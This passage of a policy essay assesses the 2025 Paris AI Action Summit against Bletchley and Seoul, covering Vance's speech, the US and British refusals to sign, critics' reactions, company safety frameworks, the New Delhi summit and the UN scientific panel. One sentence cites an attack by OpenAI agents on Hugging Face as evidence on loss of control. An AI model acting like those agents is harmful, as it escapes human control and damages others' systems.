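The organisers had better reasons too, which were to include more countries and to deal with harms that people already face. By their count in the press kit, only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none. Britain had limited Bletchley to about 100 people from some 30 countries, whereas more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris. Global rules for AI are hard to justify if most of the world has no say in them. But a larger meeting also makes agreement harder, as CSIS points out.

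The Paris statement could have been inclusive and still addressed severe risks. Ministers from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia had joined the Seoul statement, which has long sections on innovation, energy use and developing countries as well as on weapons and oversight. France could have added its own priorities to that text.

The Paris signatories also did little about present-day harms. They recognised the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and welcomed another observatory to cover energy. They listed consumer protection and intellectual property as subjects for "global reflection". If the aim was to replace speculation with action, the statement contains little action on either kind of risk, apart from the public-interest foundation.

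### Vance's speech and the two refusals

On 11 February, US Vice President JD Vance gave his first speech abroad since taking office. "I am not here to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders, according to RUSI. He wanted policies that favour growth, and Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* records his warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Vance also attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection, which he said encouraged censorship and burdened small companies. He did not stay for the next speech, by von der Leyen.

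His most interesting argument was that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competition. According to eTrade for all, he said governments should question whether such rules would serve the public or the incumbent. Safety rules can have this effect because a big company can pay lawyers and testers more easily than a start-up can. The argument is weaker against the thresholds that ministers discussed at Seoul, because those would apply to frontier models with dangerous abilities, which few start-ups can afford to build.

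The United States did not sign the Paris statement. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Their refusal does not support Bengio's criticism, because they were not seeking stronger language on safety.

Britain gave the opposite kind of reason for not signing. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The statement could have addressed some security threats even though a footnote in the Élysée text limits it to civil uses of AI. Criminals using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, for example, are both a civil matter and a security threat, and the Bletchley signatories had covered such misuse under the same restriction.

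Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. Before the summit, Bradley told Transformer that if the United States refused to sign, Britain "should strongly consider" doing the same. This makes the British refusal weak evidence of a stand on safety, although Bradley's advice does not show what the government was thinking.

China signed the final statement, although it had not joined the Seoul ministerial statement. The Prime Minister of Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, roughly twice as many countries as at Bletchley. Wildeford noticed that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had signed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Paris list. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other Bletchley countries had refused to sign, but the list shows only that they did not sign, and their reasons may have been unrelated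 to safety.

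## How others judged Paris against Bletchley and Seoul

Many observers called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", but for different reasons. Some wanted governments to continue the work on severe risks they had begun at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Others thought those two summits had focused on the wrong problems, so their disappointment with Paris gives little support to Bengio's criticism.

### Critics who shared Bengio's concern

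Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came closest to Bengio's own words. Davies reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for "greater focus and urgency" because the technology was progressing quickly. He wanted the next summit to cover the risks of AI, the economic upheaval ahead and the need for democracies to keep their lead. Bengio might hesitate over the last topic, since he thinks racing makes AI more dangerous. Because Amodei runs a large AI company, Vance's suspicion of incumbents who ask for safety rules applies more to him than to the other critics.

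Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Euronews that the Paris statement was weak and ignored security threats, and that countries had refused to sign it because of this weakness. His explanation was at best half right, since the United States objected for other reasons. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, an adviser on the Safety Report, called the leaked draft's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

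In these statements, Amodei, Tegmark and Russell criticised the summit's priorities and text but did not mention the Safety Report. The complaint about how the hosts treated the report came mainly from Ó hÉigeartaigh, Wildeford, Casper and Transformer.

Wildeford saw summits as a way for governments to agree on where AI is heading and tell companies what they expect. He argued that companies cannot decide by themselves how much risk the public should bear, and that a government acting alone may put its own industry at a disadvantage. He thought Paris had failed completely at this, although he welcomed the French investment and the new foundation for public-interest AI.

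Ó hÉigeartaigh judged Paris against three aims he attributed to Bletchley: building scientific consensus on the risks of frontier AI, giving companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and preparing for cooperation between rival countries. The finished Safety Report had gone a long way towards the first aim, whatever happened in Paris, so his complaint is strongest on the other two.

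However, Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want India to return to the Bletchley agenda. In his RUSI article, he argued that a summit covering extreme risks, inclusion and economic growth would produce weak results on each. He preferred a separate process for the security of the most advanced models, which he thought Washington would accept more easily. If he is right, a large general summit was a poor place to do what Bengio wanted, and Paris was a smaller missed opportunity than Bengio supposed. But governments had not yet built a good alternative, apart from a young network of safety institutes.

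In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Stanford political scientist Rob Reich also regretted the "demotion of safety concerns to an afterthought". He argued that DeepSeek's success disproved the idea that safety rules merely protect large companies. That does not follow, because a cheap new rival gives incumbents more reason to want protection. His better point was that governments can have both innovation and safety. As an example, he praised ROOST, a collection of free online safety tools launched at the summit.

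### Critics with other priorities

In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp argued that the summit missed an opportunity to challenge the belief that bigger AI models are always better. They run AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of automated systems. They refused to join the summit's new coalition for sustainable AI because its members accepted no enforceable obligations. They also accused governments of copying the United States by spending billions while loosening regulation.

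Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, attended the summit as delegates. They argued that the "false urgency" of an AI arms race serves a few companies that already control the infrastructure. They objected that most proposals on jobs were about retraining, and said workers should have a say in whether employers use AI at all. They also criticised the prominence of military AI on the agenda.

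They want governments to abandon the AI race, while Amodei wants democracies to win it. Bengio's position is somewhere between theirs and Amodei's. Like them, he fears the race and the power of a few companies, but his main concern is what the resulting systems might do.

Other critics found the promises vague. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, the think tank that helped organise Bengio's talk at the law firm, told Davies that texts drafted by so many countries often end up with platitudes. On fundamental rights, she said, the signatories had "just committed to talking more". In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the text's mention of information integrity but wanted concrete measures.

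Several of the experts in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* were worried about deregulation. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, said she often asks people which laws are holding AI back, and that in many areas there are none. Soon after the summit, the European Commission dropped a planned directive that would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI.

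Mike Bracken, a founder of the consultancy Public Digital, gave the best reply to these critics. He told Computer Weekly that the government events that matter are those that produce institutions and money, and that Paris had done so with Current AI, the public-interest foundation. But the foundation started with $400 million, less than 0.5% of the investment Macron announced for France. Google is also a core partner, so the foundation will have to work to stay independent of the companies whose dominance it is meant to reduce.

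These critics agree with Bengio that the summit achieved little, but they do not support his view that it should have focused on severe risks. Some of them had made similar complaints about Bletchley.

### The case for changing course

Bletchley was never an agreed standard. In 2023, campaigners objected that the organisers had invited only a few of them and that companies should not "assign and mark their own homework". In *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, they argued that existing harms already justified compulsory testing and transparency. Computer Weekly reported that Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's taskforce on frontier AI, spoke at the summit of experts' fears of "catastrophic consequences".

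Academic opinion was kinder. In *After the Summit*, Hawes and Hall (2023) judged Bletchley a success in many ways, despite difficult questions about its scope and guest list. Seoul also drew criticism from some experts and campaigners there, who thought corporate interests dominated the field of AI safety and wanted compulsory commitments instead of voluntary ones.

MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, defended the new direction most forcefully, in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. The title refers to Tegmark's complaint that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. MacCarthy argued that politicians in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the vague term "AI safety", which let them work on real dangers while keeping the alarmed experts happy. In MacCarthy's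 account, the term then drew attention to the far-fetched dangers. For MacCarthy, the missed opportunity was that Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris statement, because their signatures would have confirmed the change of direction.

MacCarthy counted chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and bias among the real dangers. He wanted governments to keep testing models for them and praised the British and American safety institutes, which had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. He and Bengio therefore agree about most of the risks and disagree mainly about loss of control.

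The Paris statement was therefore an odd text for him to celebrate, because it left out weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control. He was also wrong that Seoul had excluded almost every other concern, since ministers there wrote at length about innovation and inclusion. His best evidence of a shift towards real risks came from Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the summit. Since then, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face has made it harder to call all worries about loss of control far-fetched.

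Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who gave the summit's opening keynote, was also positive. She told Stanford HAI that leaders were trying to educate themselves and should follow "science, not science fiction". Bengio could reply that governments had commissioned the Safety Report to inform them about the science.

Alondra Nelson sat on the summit's steering committee, and on 10 February she spoke at President Macron's dinner for leaders, with Vance in the audience. In her remarks, published as *Three Fallacies* (2025), she thanked the hosts but rejected the idea that countries must choose between safety and progress. She said environmental standards had led to the catalytic converter and aviation rules had made aircraft safer. She also said AI's benefits would not arrive by themselves. Her position is close to Bengio's argument that governments must deal with AI's risks to obtain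 its benefits, so her presence in Paris should not count as approval of the outcome.

Rebecca Finlay approved of the summit, with reservations. She too was on the steering committee, so she was partly judging her own work. In a post for Partnership on AI, she wrote that the wider agenda had brought in thousands of people through side events, and that signatures from 60 governments, including China's, were a "positive and inclusive signal". She also welcomed a pledge by companies to train workers, including the people who label data for AI systems, and to protect their privacy.

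The organisers' aim of including more countries also won support. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, who worried about deregulation, still credited France with "broadening the tent". The Atlantic Council's *At the Paris AI Action Summit, the Global South rises* welcomed a consensus on shared prosperity. But a contributor to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* thought the summit had missed the opportunity to address global inequality.

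Before the summit, the organisers consulted more than 11,000 citizens and 200 experts. The Future Society, a non-profit, ran the expert consultation. Its director of global AI governance, Niki Iliadis, wrote in a paper from Renaissance Numérique (2025) that Paris had "partly addressed" the gaps in AI governance. She cited Current AI, the observatories for jobs and a public ranking of AI models by energy use. She warned that major risks would probably remain unchecked without enforceable rules.

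### The companies' safety frameworks

The promise companies made at Seoul is easier to check than most summit statements. Sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

At least seven companies had published a framework by the time of the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. Wildeford credited Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI with new ones in the run-up to Paris. Several smaller developers also published frameworks in 2024 or 2025, so the total may have been higher.

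The companies had promised to do more than publish a document. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, announced that most of the original sixteen had not met every part of the promise. It counted Meta and xAI among them, although both had published something. xAI's framework was a draft. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company named the tests it would use but not the scores that would trigger safeguards, and that it admitted its plans for loss of control were unfinished.

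By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had frontier safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral's lack of a framework is embarrassing for France because Macron promoted the company heavily at the summit.

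The documents are also weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. One of them, Siméon Campos, also criticized the Paris summit.

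Bengio's group reported in its second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. The Paris deadline probably helped, and Wildeford thought it had. This is the best evidence that the summit series still contributed to safety in February 2025, but the credit belongs mostly to the ministers and companies who set the deadline at Seoul. The French hosts could have used the summit to question Mistral and the other companies that missed the deadline.

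### New Delhi and the end of the safety summits

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at about 300,000. Ninety countries, including the United States, Britain and China, support the final declaration, as do the EU and a UN agency (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

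The signatories reached this near-consensus by promising very little. They recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and endorsed voluntary, industry-led measures and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. They named no specific danger and did not mention frontier models or the Safety Report. Britain accepted this text, although it is no more substantial on national security than the one Britain had refused to sign in Paris.

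The companies' promises became weaker too. Thirteen developers agreed to share anonymised data about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes this as a retreat from Seoul, where companies had promised to define intolerable risks and to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. IAPS adds that the Seoul promises had limited practical effect.

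The Safety Report was at least visible in New Delhi, where Bengio presented the second edition and discussed it with ministers. He also took part in a session on science in AI governance with the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and Anne Bouverot, who had kept loss of control off the Paris agenda. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* describes the tone as professional and diplomatic.

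The New Delhi summit drew criticism similar to that of Paris. Amnesty International said it had failed to stop harmful uses of AI such as predictive policing, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026) described both summits as trade fairs as much as diplomatic meetings. But Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo she liked India's emphasis on welfare and happiness, which she thought no Western host would have chosen.

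Paris therefore seems to have changed the summit series, at least for the following year. Brookings describes the focus moving from safety in Britain and South Korea to "action" in Paris, and then to the spread of AI in India. France did not cause all of this. India had its own reasons to concentrate on development, and the Trump administration told the New Delhi summit that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI. After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

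Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that each summit brought some progress, but that the summits have become too crowded to produce serious agreements. It considers smaller meetings more promising, along with scientist-led work such as the Safety Report, which can build trust between rival countries. The obstacle is that the United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not back the Safety Report's 2026 edition.

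Some safety work has moved elsewhere, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the US government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that the scheme is voluntary and that the order does not explain how officials should test the models.

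### The UN scientific panel

The Paris signatories also supported a UN scientific panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up later in 2025 with 40 experts from every region. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Paris deserves only a little of the credit, because governments had already committed to creating the panel at the UN in 2024.

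The panel covers a wider range of subjects than the Safety Report, including AI's benefits, human rights and culture. Its members found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. They also wrote that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Like the experts on the Safety Report, they described the evidence dilemma and made no policy recommendations.

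Bengio and the other panel members presented their report in plenary at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, which was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and open to all 193 UN member states. The Safety Report's supporters had wanted it to get this kind of hearing in Paris.

The consultations before the dialogue also suggest why governments may keep choosing agendas like those of Paris and New Delhi. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments gave priority to building countries' AI capacity and most other groups gave priority to safety. Those who chose to respond may not be typical, but the split matches the reactions to Paris, which disappointed researchers and campaigners much more than most of the governments that signed.

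Participants at a Brookings meeting later in July saw growing agreement about AI risks across international forums, which they attributed partly to the Safety Report and the UN report. Bengio helped lead both reports, so neither is fully independent confirmation of the other. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors have also argued that the UN panel's report does not establish its independence. The panel has a three-year mandate and will publish its first full report in 2027. Governments have so far agreed to only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva the same year.
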